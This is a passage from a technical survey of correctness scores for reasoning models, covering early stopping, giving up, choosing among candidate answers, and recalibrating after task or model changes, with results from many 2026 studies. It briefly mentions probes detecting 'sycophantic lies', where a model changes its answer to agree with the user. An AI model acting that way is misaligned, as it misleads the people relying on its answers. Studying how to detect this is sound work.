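Even then, the regimes had exceptions. For a distilled Llama model on grade-school arithmetic, LearnStop saved 28 points less than the best single signal, because the model's reasoning was so short that interrupting it used more computation than it saved.

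The third regime resulted largely from the statistical method. GPQA left 79 questions for calibration. With that many questions and about 100 candidate thresholds, the July bound is 22 points above the observed loss rate, so even a rule that lost no answers would have failed a 15% limit. A revised version from November 2026 drops the three regimes and uses an exact binomial test. With a stricter limit of 5%, the test certified LearnStop on GPQA for both Qwen3 models, with savings of 11% and 19%. Returning to the looser kind of bound cut LearnStop's average saving across all settings from 22.7% to 0.9%. The revision leaves out AIME, where about 68% of questions in the July data had no right answer at any point, so little is known about safe stopping there.

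The revised version also adds a simpler baseline, a fixed token budget for every question, certified on the same data. Rules based on one signal saved less than the fixed budget in most settings. LearnStop saved 10 to 17 points more than the budget on mathematics with Qwen3, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro. In 8 of 15 settings, the better choice between LearnStop and the fixed budget changed at least once as the limit on lost answers rose from 5% to 20%.

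Dong and colleagues also tested a probe on hidden states. Unlike the probe of Zhang and colleagues, theirs determines when to stop without the model first producing a short answer. The table gives the share of computation saved with Qwen3-8B. In the lower two rows, reprocessing a token of earlier reasoning takes a quarter as much computation as generating a new one.

| | Fixed budget | LearnStop | Hidden-state probe |
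|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, no charge for rereading | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, no charge for rereading | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |
| MATH-500, rereading charged | 7.1% | 0% | 9.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, rereading charged | 22.5% | 0% | 14.7% |

The probe's AUROC was only 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, which probably explains its weak results when the computation for rereading isn't counted. When it is counted, rereading at LearnStop's 14 interruptions cancels all its savings, while the probe method prompts the model for an answer only once. A better probe might change the ranking again, since this one was a single linear classifier on one model.

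These charges matter most to customers who use a model through an API. In the July version, one rule saved 32% of tokens when the server could resume from its stored state, but used 121% more when the reasoning had to be sent again after every interruption.

LearnStop's guarantee covers only the answers lost by stopping early. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, about 3% of answers were lost, within the 5% limit, but the model still got 43% of the questions wrong, compared with 41% with full reasoning. A system that also decides whether to release the answer therefore needs a separate bound on selective risk. The operator can't monitor lost answers from normal traffic, because stopping prevents the model from producing the answer needed for comparison, so some cases with known answers have to run to the end.

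The revised version of LearnStop trains its classifier to predict whether stopping is safe, meaning that either the current answer is right or full reasoning would also end in a wrong answer. Training the classifier on correctness alone reduced the saving in computation by 4 to 10 points on mathematics with Qwen3, although correctness did better in 3 of the 15 settings. Like the improvement label, the safe-to-stop label is better suited to saving computation than to deciding which answers to release.

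### When a predicted saving disappears

A looped language model can run its layers a different number of times for each token. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and up to eight iterations. Their halting heads output the probability of stopping after each iteration. The heads learn from the language-modelling loss and a preference for early stops, without correctness labels.

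In a 370-million-parameter model, the head's probabilities implied an average of 3.7 iterations per token, but the tokens ran for 7.8. The standard rule stops a token once its stopping probabilities add up to 90%. A head that puts 33% on the first iteration and 18% on the eighth can have a low average, but its total can't reach 90% before the eighth iteration. Reporting the average would suggest that the model saves more than half of the computation, when the real saving is about 3%.

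Lowering the 90% requirement made the predictions worse, because training had blended the states from all eight iterations and never taught the model to predict from a single one. Scoring every iteration separately fixed this only when combined with a strong penalty on late stopping. The model then ran an average of 2.8 iterations per token.

Most of that gain disappeared when the model generated 32 texts at once. Each batch has to continue until its slowest token stops, which took 4.4 iterations on average. The model ran 1.6 times as fast as with all eight iterations, while a fixed depth equal to the average per token would have made it 2.3 times as fast. With as much computation as the batch actually used, a model without a halting head was almost as good. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in Ouro, a released model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its tokens skipped about 10% of their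 iterations, but a batch of 32 skipped only about 1%.

It is easier to save time in practice by ending a whole response early. Dong and colleagues measured response times with 16 requests running at once, and the average time fell in proportion to the number of tokens, probably because a finished request can leave the batch and make room for another. On MATH-500, LearnStop took 80% as long as full reasoning.

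Illouz's program for Gated Answer Resampling kept computing the whole batch and discarded the results for finished puzzles, but counted only the unfinished ones towards the computation used. The figures of 2.03 and 7.08 runs are therefore what an efficient implementation could achieve, not measurements of running time.

### Giving up

A low correctness score can mean that the model needs more computation or will never solve the problem. Giving up is therefore a separate decision from accepting an answer, and it requires its own estimate of whether more computation would help. Deciding during a run whether to give up is called dynamic abstention.

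| | More computation would probably help | More computation would probably not help |
|---|---|---|
| Current answer probably right | Accept, unless errors are very costly | Accept |
| Current answer probably wrong | Continue | Give up: withhold the answer or pass the case on |

Gated Answer Resampling has no such action, and this uses a lot of computation. The 17 or so PPBench puzzles that went through all 64 retries used about 59% of all the retries. Each additional puzzle solved took about 20 runs over the first 16 retries and about 83 over the next 48. After the last retry, the rule returns its highest-scoring grid even though the head rejected it. A system that can refer cases to a person should withhold that grid.

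It is difficult to tell early that a model won't solve a problem. Krishna and colleagues measured how much a model's internal state changed from one step to the next. At step 16, the state had nearly stopped changing on puzzles the model had solved, but was still changing a great deal on unsolved ones. Among the unsolved puzzles, it was changing about as much on those the model would later solve as on those it would not solve by step 512. Difficulty ratings didn't separate these two groups either, and the puzzles that stayed unsolved were rated slightly easier, if anything. The amount of change can thus help detect that a computation has finished, but at step 16 it gives little reason to stop one that hasn't.

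Stopping early can save many tokens when the model often fails. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed token budget saved 24% to 33% of tokens, and 12 to 20 percentage points of that came from questions the model would have got wrong anyway. The budget shortens the reasoning on those questions, but the user still receives a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues describe another method, Conformal Thinking, which has a separate threshold for giving up.

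An operator can validate such a threshold by letting labelled cases run to the end and counting how many of the runs it would have stopped reach a right answer. The acceptable rate of these mistakes depends on what happens after a run is abandoned. In the earlier example, a released error counted as 20 units of loss and a referral to a person as 1. Abandoning a solvable case leads to at most one unnecessary referral, so the operator can tolerate many more wrongly abandoned cases than wrongly accepted answers.

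## Choosing among candidate answers by the score

A system can produce many candidate answers to the same problem and return the one with the highest score, instead of running longer. The accuracy of any such method cannot exceed pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K candidates is right. How close a system gets to that limit depends on how well it can identify a right candidate.

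### Finding a right answer and identifying it

Suppose a model produces 100 candidates for a puzzle and 8 of them are right. The head accepts 99% of right candidates, so on average it accepts 7.92 of the 8. The rest depends on its false acceptance rate:

| False acceptance rate | Wrong candidates accepted, out of 92 | Share of accepted candidates that are right | Chance of at least one acceptance if all 100 are wrong |
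|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 90% | 63% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 63% | 99% |

The last column, which assumes that the head's errors are independent, is the most worrying for a system that decides which answers to release. Even at a false acceptance rate of 1%, the head accepts a wrong answer for most unsolved puzzles. If half of all puzzles have 8 right candidates and half have none, and the system returns a random accepted candidate, only about 55% of the returned answers are right at that rate.

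Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, doesn't need a head that predicts correctness. But if the puzzle has one solution and 8 candidates are correct, voting fails whenever more than 8 others are the same wrong answer.

### Why the highest score is too high

The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the answer that received it. Let q be the score that a noise-free head would give a candidate, and let the actual score be s = q + e, where the error e averages zero. Choosing the highest s favours candidates with a high e as well as those with a high q, so the chosen candidate's error is positive on average.

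The size of the effect is easy to calculate if q and e are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ_q² + σ_e²). The highest of N scores lies m_N standard deviations above the mean on average, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. Noise accounts for a share σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²) of that distance, so:

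average overstatement = m_N × σ_e² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

With a mean of 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, this gives:

| Candidates | m_N | Average highest score | Average true quality of that candidate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates N, roughly as the square root of ln N, but it has no upper limit. Selection still helps here because the true quality of the chosen candidate also rises. If all candidates were equally good, the rise in the highest score would come entirely from noise.

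Calibration on individual answers doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model gets every candidate right on half of all problems and every candidate wrong on the other half. The head scores 90% of right candidates 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and it scores 10% of wrong candidates 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The head is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the candidates it scores 0.9 are right, as are 10% of those it scores 0.1. But with ten candidates per problem, at least one candidate scores 0.9 on 65% of the problems the model always gets wrong and on nearly all the problems it always gets right. Only 61% of the returned answers with a score of 0.9 are then right, and with 100 candidates the figure is 50%. An operator therefore has to calibrate the score on selected answers, using the same number of candidates as in actual use. A developer who trains the model on selected answers also trains it on the wrong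 answers that scored 0.9.

More candidates can reduce accuracy, which the normal model does not predict. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran Tiny Recursive Models for 6,400 steps and returned the answer from the step with the highest score. Accuracy on Maze-Hard was 85.1%, compared with 91.6% for an ordinary run. When a program that checked the answers made the selection instead, the long runs also reached 91.6%. The extra steps had found almost no new solutions, and in about 6.5% of mazes the head gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one from the same run. Accuracy can fall in this way when some wrong answers score as high as any right answer, because a longer search is more likely to find them.

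### Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model

The noisy sampling method that Sghaier and colleagues published in May 2026 needs no retraining. The program starts K runs (usually 100) on the same puzzle and adds Gaussian noise to the internal state at each step, typically for 16 steps. It then returns the answer with the highest final score.

Without the noise, all 100 runs would be identical. In many of the model's failures, its internal state stays in a region that gives a wrong answer. On one such puzzle, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed there, while 8 left and found the right answer, the same proportion as in the worked example. None of the first 5 runs left, and only one of the first 25 did.

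The noise has to go into the internal state. When the researchers instead sampled each cell from the model's output probabilities, 100 samples only raised the share of puzzles with a correct candidate from 81.2% to 81.5%. The head could not have distinguished those samples anyway, because it reads the internal state, which was the same for all of them.

The head's raw output is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is right. The average final scores mentioned earlier, near 1 for right runs and near 0 for wrong ones, correspond to logits of about +6 and −6. With averages that far apart, noise rarely makes a wrong run score higher than a right one.

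The table compares selection by the head with majority voting. In N-Queens, the model must complete a board so that no queen attacks another, and most test boards have several solutions. Maze-Hard appears twice because its answer key stores only one shortest path for each maze, although other paths can be equally short.

| Task | Candidates | Ordinary run | Head | Majority vote | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
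| Pencil Puzzle Bench, validation | 100 | 81.2% | 94.6% | 86.2% | 96.0% |
| N-Queens, 10×10 | 20 | 82.4% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 95.2% |
| N-Queens, 16×16 | 20 | 48.1% | 75.5% | 43.1% | 82.1% |
| Maze-Hard, stored path only | 100 | 83.8% | 84.5% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| Maze-Hard, any shortest path | 100 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

On the pencil puzzles, the head selected a correct answer for 98.5% of the puzzles that had at least one correct candidate. A single run with as much computation as all 100 candidates reached 83.4%. On Sudoku-Extreme, using the head to select answers raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75%, just below the pass@100 of 99.06%.

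On N-Queens, voting did worse than an ordinary run because the correct candidates were split among different solutions, while the wrong ones were often identical. Many runs returned the starting board with no queens added, and the head gave those boards scores near zero.

Running the candidates one after another and stopping at the first score above 0.9 reduced the average number of steps per pencil puzzle from 1,600 to 76. Accuracy was 94.9%, about the same as with all 100 candidates. A fully loaded graphics processor could answer about 18 times as many puzzles per second. Gated Answer Resampling later used the same idea with fresh starting states.

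### Where voting beats the head

On Maze-Hard, the noise produced many new right answers, but the head recovered few of them. Voting did better than the head under both ways of marking. The answer key accounts for about 40% of the gap between the head and pass@100. It may also have made the head less accurate. A grid that differs from the stored path is marked wrong during training, so the head learns to give some valid paths a low score.

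The head also became unreliable on Sudoku-Extreme when the noise was strong. With 25 candidates per puzzle, choosing by its score was 98.5% accurate at noise levels up to 0.3, but only 80.0% accurate at a level of 1.0. Majority voting stayed within 4 points of its peak of 98.5%, and pass@25 hardly changed, so the right answers were still among the candidates. The number of candidates didn't change either, which means the scores had become worse. Strong noise probably pushes the internal state into regions that were rare in the head's training.

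Tuning the noise to maximize pass@K could make the system worse, because the noise level has to suit the selection method as well as the search.

### Testing in advance whether the head can help

Corbett and colleagues use the head during the runs as well as at the end. They run 16 noisy copies of a Tiny Recursive Model and give each a weight. After every step, the program multiplies each weight by the head's probability raised to a power β, so a larger β gives the score more influence. When a few runs hold most of the weight, the program copies those runs and drops ones with less weight.

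Suppose 2 of 10 equally weighted runs are correct. If the head scores the correct runs 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.3, one reweighting with β = 1 raises the correct runs' share of the weight from 20% to 43%. If the scores are 0.995 and 0.990 instead, the share rises only to 20.1%.

In general, if p is the share of weight on right runs, then:

rate of change of p as β rises = p × (1 − p) × Δ

where Δ is the average log-score of right runs minus that of wrong runs. The researchers call the head aligned if Δ is never negative as β rises from 0 to the value in use. Giving high scores more weight then cannot reduce the share on right runs. Alignment is a property of runs on the *same* puzzle, so a head that only recognizes hard puzzles has a Δ of zero.

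Their lemma gives a condition under which the head must be aligned. Let η be the head's probability, and suppose that among the runs with any given η, a share η is right. Then any score that rises with η is aligned. This holds because reweighting depends only on η, so it doesn't change the share of right runs at each value of η. The covariance between being right and the score therefore equals the covariance between η and the score, which can't be negative because the score rises with η.

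The lemma assumes that the head is calibrated among the candidates for a single puzzle. Cross-entropy training rewards calibration on average over all training puzzles, a much weaker condition. The head in the easy-and-impossible example is calibrated on average but does not meet the lemma's condition on either kind of problem. Alignment also permits a Δ of zero, so even a head that meets the condition may not help.

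Measuring Δ requires labels, but Corbett and colleagues also derive a test that does not:

change in p ≤ (β / 2) × largest standard deviation of the log-scores

The largest standard deviation is the highest value it reaches as β rises from 0. The bound holds because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most 1/2. If all candidates get nearly the same score, reweighting can change very little.

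On Maze-Hard, the standard deviation was at most 0.04, so one reweighting with β = 1 could shift at most 2 percentage points of weight. Perfect selection could have gained about 5 points, since an ordinary run solved 86.6% of mazes and at least one of the 16 candidates was right in 91.3%. The researchers had chosen the settings without using Maze-Hard data, and the test showed without labels that the possible shift was too small. The evaluation then confirmed the problem, with 85.6% accuracy for the guided method and 85.2% for a single noisy run. On Sudoku-Extreme, the upper bound on the shift was at least 12.5 points at β = 0.25, and accuracy rose from 85.9% to 98.0%.

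Widely spread scores can still favour wrong answers, so a head that passes the test may not be useful. A head can also fail the test and still work for best-of-N selection. For example, a head that gives right runs 0.995 and wrong runs 0.990 fails, but choosing the highest score would always pick a right run if there is one. This limitation made little difference on Maze-Hard, where the ranking was also weak. The average final score there was 0.995 although only 85.6% of candidates were right, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 after 3 steps to 0.68 after 48.

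Voting and the head were roughly tied on Maze-Hard in this study, at 86.0% and 86.9%, and results varied by about 4 points between parts of the test set. Sghaier and colleagues found a clear advantage for voting, but they used 100 candidates, stronger noise and a different trained model. Picking the highest score tends to select candidates whose scores are too high, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. It would favour voting more at 100 candidates than at 16, though neither study isolated its effect.

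Using the head during the runs gave no advantage over using it once at the end. On pencil puzzles, reweighting at every step reached 77.9%, compared with 79.5% for choosing the highest final score. Summing each run's log-scores over all steps did help when the researchers added strong random noise to the logits. On sudokus that the ordinary model fails to solve, the noise lowered the success rate from 88.4% to 65.3% when selecting by the final score, but only from 88.1% to 83.9% when selecting by the sum. Summing helps because independent errors partly cancel out, so it would help less if the head made the same mistake at every step.

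### Scoring candidates together

In the easy-and-impossible example, a score of 0.9 is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the other nine candidates for the same problem got 0.1. A head that processes one candidate at a time can't use that information. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head for language models that processes all the candidates together.

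The Multi-Sequence Verifier is a single transformer layer. It takes the language model's last-layer states at the answer tokens of every candidate and uses attention to relate each answer to the others. Some of its attention patterns cover all candidates, while others cover only candidates with the same answer or a single candidate. The verifier also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It outputs a probability that each candidate is correct, and is trained with cross-entropy on 64 responses to each of 224 mathematics problems.

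Most of the tests used a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy with 64 candidates. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates with the same answer. The separate verifier is a 7-billion-parameter model that evaluates one solution at a time.

| Dataset | Average candidate | Majority vote | Probe | Probe with weighted vote | Separate verifier | Multi-Sequence Verifier |
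|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1% | 48.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| AMC12 | 39.7% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| AIME | 27.5% | 35.9% | 49.0% | 47.9% | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3% | 27.9% | 33.4% | 32.1% | 33.9% | 35.4% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 6%" is relative to the best alternative. It comes from AMC12, where it amounts to about five of 134 problems. Gains appear on all five datasets but are smaller on the others. Choosing by the score had no clear advantage with only four candidates.

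A version of the verifier that saw one candidate at a time did no better than the probe, so the gain comes from seeing the other candidates, not from the extra parameters. That version's accuracy on OlympiadBench also fell from 49.0% with 16 candidates to 46.3% with 64, which shows that adding candidates can hurt.

Calibration on the selected answers follows the pattern expected from selection bias. On MATH, the probe's Brier score for the answers it selected got 27% worse as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 64. The one-at-a-time version's score got 33% worse, while the joint verifier's hardly changed. On AMC12, however, the joint verifier's Brier score got 18% worse. With 64 candidates, its expected calibration error on selected answers ranged from 0.07 on AIME to 0.17 on AMC12, so an operator would still need to recalibrate it before using its scores to release answers.

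The verifier scores 16 finished candidates in about 0.006 seconds. Prompting the 1.5-billion-parameter model to read all 16 and pick the best took about 130 seconds and was less accurate on every dataset. The joint verifier takes longer when it also scores intermediate answers so that the system can stop early. For 64 candidates on AIME without early stopping, it added 23 seconds to a run of more than two minutes, compared with 0.01 seconds for the probe and 119 seconds for the separate verifier. Early stopping saved more time than this scoring added. On MATH, the system matched the best accuracy of the one-at-a-time methods in about half the time.

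The verifier needs a program that decides whether two answers are equivalent, but that program can be inaccurate if the verifier trains with it. When the verifier trained with random decisions, its accuracy on Omni-MATH fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%, while the accuracy of the probe with a weighted vote fell from 32.1% to 24.6% with random decisions. A verifier trained with accurate decisions dropped to 25.1% when it received random ones. All these results are for mathematics and for models with at most 8 billion parameters.

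### Comparing candidates in pairs

A language model can also judge its own candidates without a trained head. When it rates each one separately, which is the usual method, it often gives many of them the top score. In one example from *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model rated 12 of 16 programs 10 out of 10, although only 4 of the 16 were correct.

V1 shows the model two candidates at a time and asks it to rate each from 1 to 10. The higher-rated candidate wins, and a larger difference in ratings makes the comparison count for more. Every candidate first gets a minimum number of comparisons. The remaining comparisons go to pairs with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. The candidate with the best weighted win rate becomes the answer.

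With 16 candidates, pairwise comparison raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, from 66.1% with separate ratings to 73.3%. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 GitHub issues and then judged them without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, choosing by separate ratings resolved 28.3%, and choosing by pairwise comparison resolved 33.3%.

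Pairwise comparison takes a lot of computation. The researchers used up to three comparisons per candidate, so 16 candidates needed as many as 48 extra calls to the model. But using those calls to generate more candidates and rate each one separately was less effective. With 64 calls in total, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks with pairwise comparison and 33% with separate ratings.

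A program's win rate measures how it compares with the other candidates, not how likely it is to be correct. If all 16 programs are wrong, one still wins the tournament, possibly with a perfect record. Pairwise comparison can therefore select a candidate, but the system needs another score to decide whether to release it.

### Taking the first candidate to halt

*Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) used halting time as the score. Three Tiny Recursive Models worked in parallel on four rotated versions of each sudoku, making 12 runs, and the system returned the answer from the first run whose head signalled a stop. This method reached 97.2% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 91.5% for averaging the 12 runs' output probabilities. The average puzzle took 18.5 steps in total instead of 192.

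Dillon's explanation is that runs that meet no contradictions settle quickly and are usually right. But the first run to halt is also the first whose score crosses the threshold, so choosing it still uses the head. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and mainly compares this method with averaging, which ignores the head. It doesn't show that choosing the first run to halt is better than choosing the one with the highest final score.

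Other results suggest that this rule depends heavily on how reliable the early scores are. When Sghaier and colleagues stopped at the first score above 0.9, accuracy on pencil puzzles was 94.9% with one run at a time, 94.2% with 16 in parallel and 92.3% with 50. More parallel runs make it more likely that one is wrong but confident within the first few steps. On Maze-Hard, Corbett and colleagues found that a similar rule with a threshold of 0.95 stopped after about 3 of 48 steps and lost about 2 points of accuracy compared with waiting for the final scores. On Sudoku-Extreme, the same rule used 14.5% of the steps and lost almost no accuracy.

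### Voting, the head or both

The choice depends mainly on how common right answers are, whether they agree with each other, and how well the head ranks candidates for the same problem.

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| The right answer is usually the most common one, and the head ranks candidates poorly | Voting |
| Right answers are rare or take several valid forms, and the head ranks candidates well | Head |
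| Equivalent answers are easy to recognize, and both agreement and the head carry information | Both |
| Right candidates often exist, but neither method finds them | A better head or an outside check |

The simplest way to combine voting with the score is to vote only among the candidates that the head accepts. In the worked example with 5% false acceptance, the head accepts about 8 right candidates and 5 wrong ones. If the puzzle has only one solution, the right ones all agree, so they usually win the vote even if the wrong ones agree too. On a puzzle with no right candidates, the vote can still choose a wrong answer, so the system should also require a minimum number of accepted candidates to agree.

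Weighted voting improved the probe's accuracy on three of Kim and colleagues' five datasets and reduced it on the other two, AIME and Omni-MATH. On one problem, only one of 16 candidates was right, and the probe scored it highest, but a wrong answer won the weighted vote. A joint verifier can learn how much weight to give agreement among candidates, but it needs labelled training data and access to the model's internal states.

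Better candidates still need to be checked. Shi and colleagues' search method changes the puzzle's input, for example by filling in a tentative guess, and reruns the model from the start. On Tapa, a grid-shading puzzle, the method reached 95.9% when a program checked the candidates but 86.7% when it used the model's own scores and agreement between answers instead.

To choose a method, an operator can generate the planned number of candidates for a set of labelled problems and compare pass@K, voting, the head, and voting combined with the head on those same candidates. Repeating the comparison with fewer candidates shows whether the extra ones still help. If the system also withholds answers, the operator sets the acceptance threshold on fresh labelled problems.

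## Rechecking the score when tasks, models or settings change

A measured selective risk applies to one population of questions, one version of the model and one set of settings. After the test, users can ask harder questions of the same kind or bring a new kind of task. The developer can update the model and keep the old head. An engineer can change the prompt, the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights. These are all forms of distribution shift, but they damage the score in different ways and need different checks.

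### Harder questions of the same kind

Suppose a head accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, however hard the questions are. The table shows what happens to 100 answers at different levels of model accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 72 | 2 | 74% | 2.7% |
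| 50% | 45 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 18 | 8 | 26% | 31% |

The head's acceptance rates are the same in every row, but selective risk rises from 2.7% when the model is right 80% of the time to 31% when it is right 20% of the time. The AUROC can stay the same, so an operator who tracked only AUROC could miss the increase in risk.

The scores also stop being calibrated when the model's accuracy changes. At 80% accuracy, a calibrated head would give the accepted answers an average score of 0.973, but at 20% accuracy only 69% of them are right. An operator who knows the new accuracy can correct the scores. The odds that the model is right have fallen from 4 to 0.25, so the operator divides the odds of every score by 16. A score of 0.973 has odds of 36, which become 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. This correction works only if right answers and wrong answers each still get the same scores as before.

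Salem and colleagues observed this failure in an experiment. They set a threshold for a 10% error limit on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. For Qwen3-4B, the average selective risk rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, and the share of trials above the limit rose from 11% to the 47% mentioned earlier. They had defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold used, which might have caused the failure. When they defined difficulty by a different model's scores, risk still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, depending on the model.

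The head itself can also do worse on harder questions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false statements, using statements that took more and more steps to check. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the internal state still contained a usable signal that the first probe missed. The researchers wrote the statements, and the harder ones were also longer, so the result may not carry over fully to a head that scores a model's own answers.

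The two effects compound. If accuracy fell to 20% and the head now accepted 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, selective risk would be 63%.

### A new kind of task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answers were right. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, but AUROC fell sharply for most other pairs.

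A linear probe corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5. The paper calls this near-orthogonal, although 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. More similar probes transferred better, but similarity explained only about a third of the variation in how much AUROC they lost.

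Even when trained on six datasets, probes did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes also did worse than that probe.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that failed transfer does not rule out a common direction. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but barely beat chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a general direction exists. After removing the general directions from the internal states, the researchers could still train probes that worked on one kind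 and were close to chance on the rest. The model therefore has both general and specific directions, and a probe trained on one kind of task can pick up a mixture of them.

They also showed why ordinary cosine similarity can mislead. It weights all 8,192 dimensions of the internal state equally, but their data varied mainly along fewer than 100. When they weighted the dimensions by how much the states vary, similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, up from 56%. An operator can't use this method to predict transfer to an unlabelled task, because the calculation needs a probe already trained on that task.

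The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of statement in the test, while Azizian and colleagues trained their probes on six datasets and tested them on a seventh. Both results support collecting labelled examples of every kind of task the system will handle. Azizian and colleagues' evidence is more direct for a correctness head, because their probes judged the model's own answers.

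### Which signals survive in programming

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studied smaller changes of task. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten programs per problem and judged each one with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers used programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) to train predictors of whether a program would pass its tests, then applied the predictors to different problems in another of these languages.

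One predictor uses a method called causal localization. The researchers looked for a six-dimensional part of the model's internal state that controls its verdict, meaning that copying this part from one run into another also transfers the "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe on those six numbers alone. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the predictors.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
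|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe on the full internal state | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Probe on the six numbers | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The probability of "Yes" needs no labelled training data and worked almost as well in a new language. There, the probes lost much of their advantage over this score with Qwen3-Coder and all of it with gpt-oss. An operator who tests a probe only on familiar data could therefore easily choose the wrong method for a new language.

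The predictors' remaining ability to predict correctness came mostly from recognizing hard problems. In a new language, every predictor had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 when comparing programs for the same problem. Across problems, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's internal state before the model wrote any code reached 0.755, close to the 0.779 of a probe that read it after the model finished the program.

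Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the model's *verdict* was right. This differs from predicting whether the program is correct, because a "No" verdict is right when the program is wrong. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, the six-number probe had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the full probe and 0.643 for the model's confidence in its verdict. With gpt-oss, causal localization had no significant advantage. Probes transferred less well to a new benchmark, and full-state probes trained on algorithmic puzzles from LiveCodeBench performed at about chance on the more practical tasks of BigCodeBench, with an AUROC of 0.48 for both models.

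### An updated model under an old head

Updating a model can change what its internal states mean, how often it is right and which errors it makes. A head fitted to the old version can fail for any of these reasons.

Ying and colleagues found indirect evidence of the first. In the base versions of two Llama models, before the training that turns them into chat models, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. They fitted new probes to each version, so the comparison shows that further training rearranges the directions, but it doesn't test how an old probe would do on a new model.

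A better model can also make the head look worse. In the example above with 80% accuracy, the head accepts 2 of 20 wrong answers and rejects 18. Suppose an update corrects 10 of the 18 rejected answers. The model is now right 90% of the time, but the head still accepts the same 2 wrong answers, now out of 10, so its false acceptance rate doubles to 20%. Selective risk is 2.4%, twice the 1.2% that the operator would expect from the table.

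### Changed inference settings

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely next token, and it affects any score calculated from temperature-adjusted probabilities. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 70%, halving the temperature squares the odds and raises the probability to about 84%. The answer would then pass an 80% threshold although the model has no new information. A head that reads the internal state avoids this direct effect, but a new temperature still changes which answers the model writes. Storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) also changes the internal states that the head reads.

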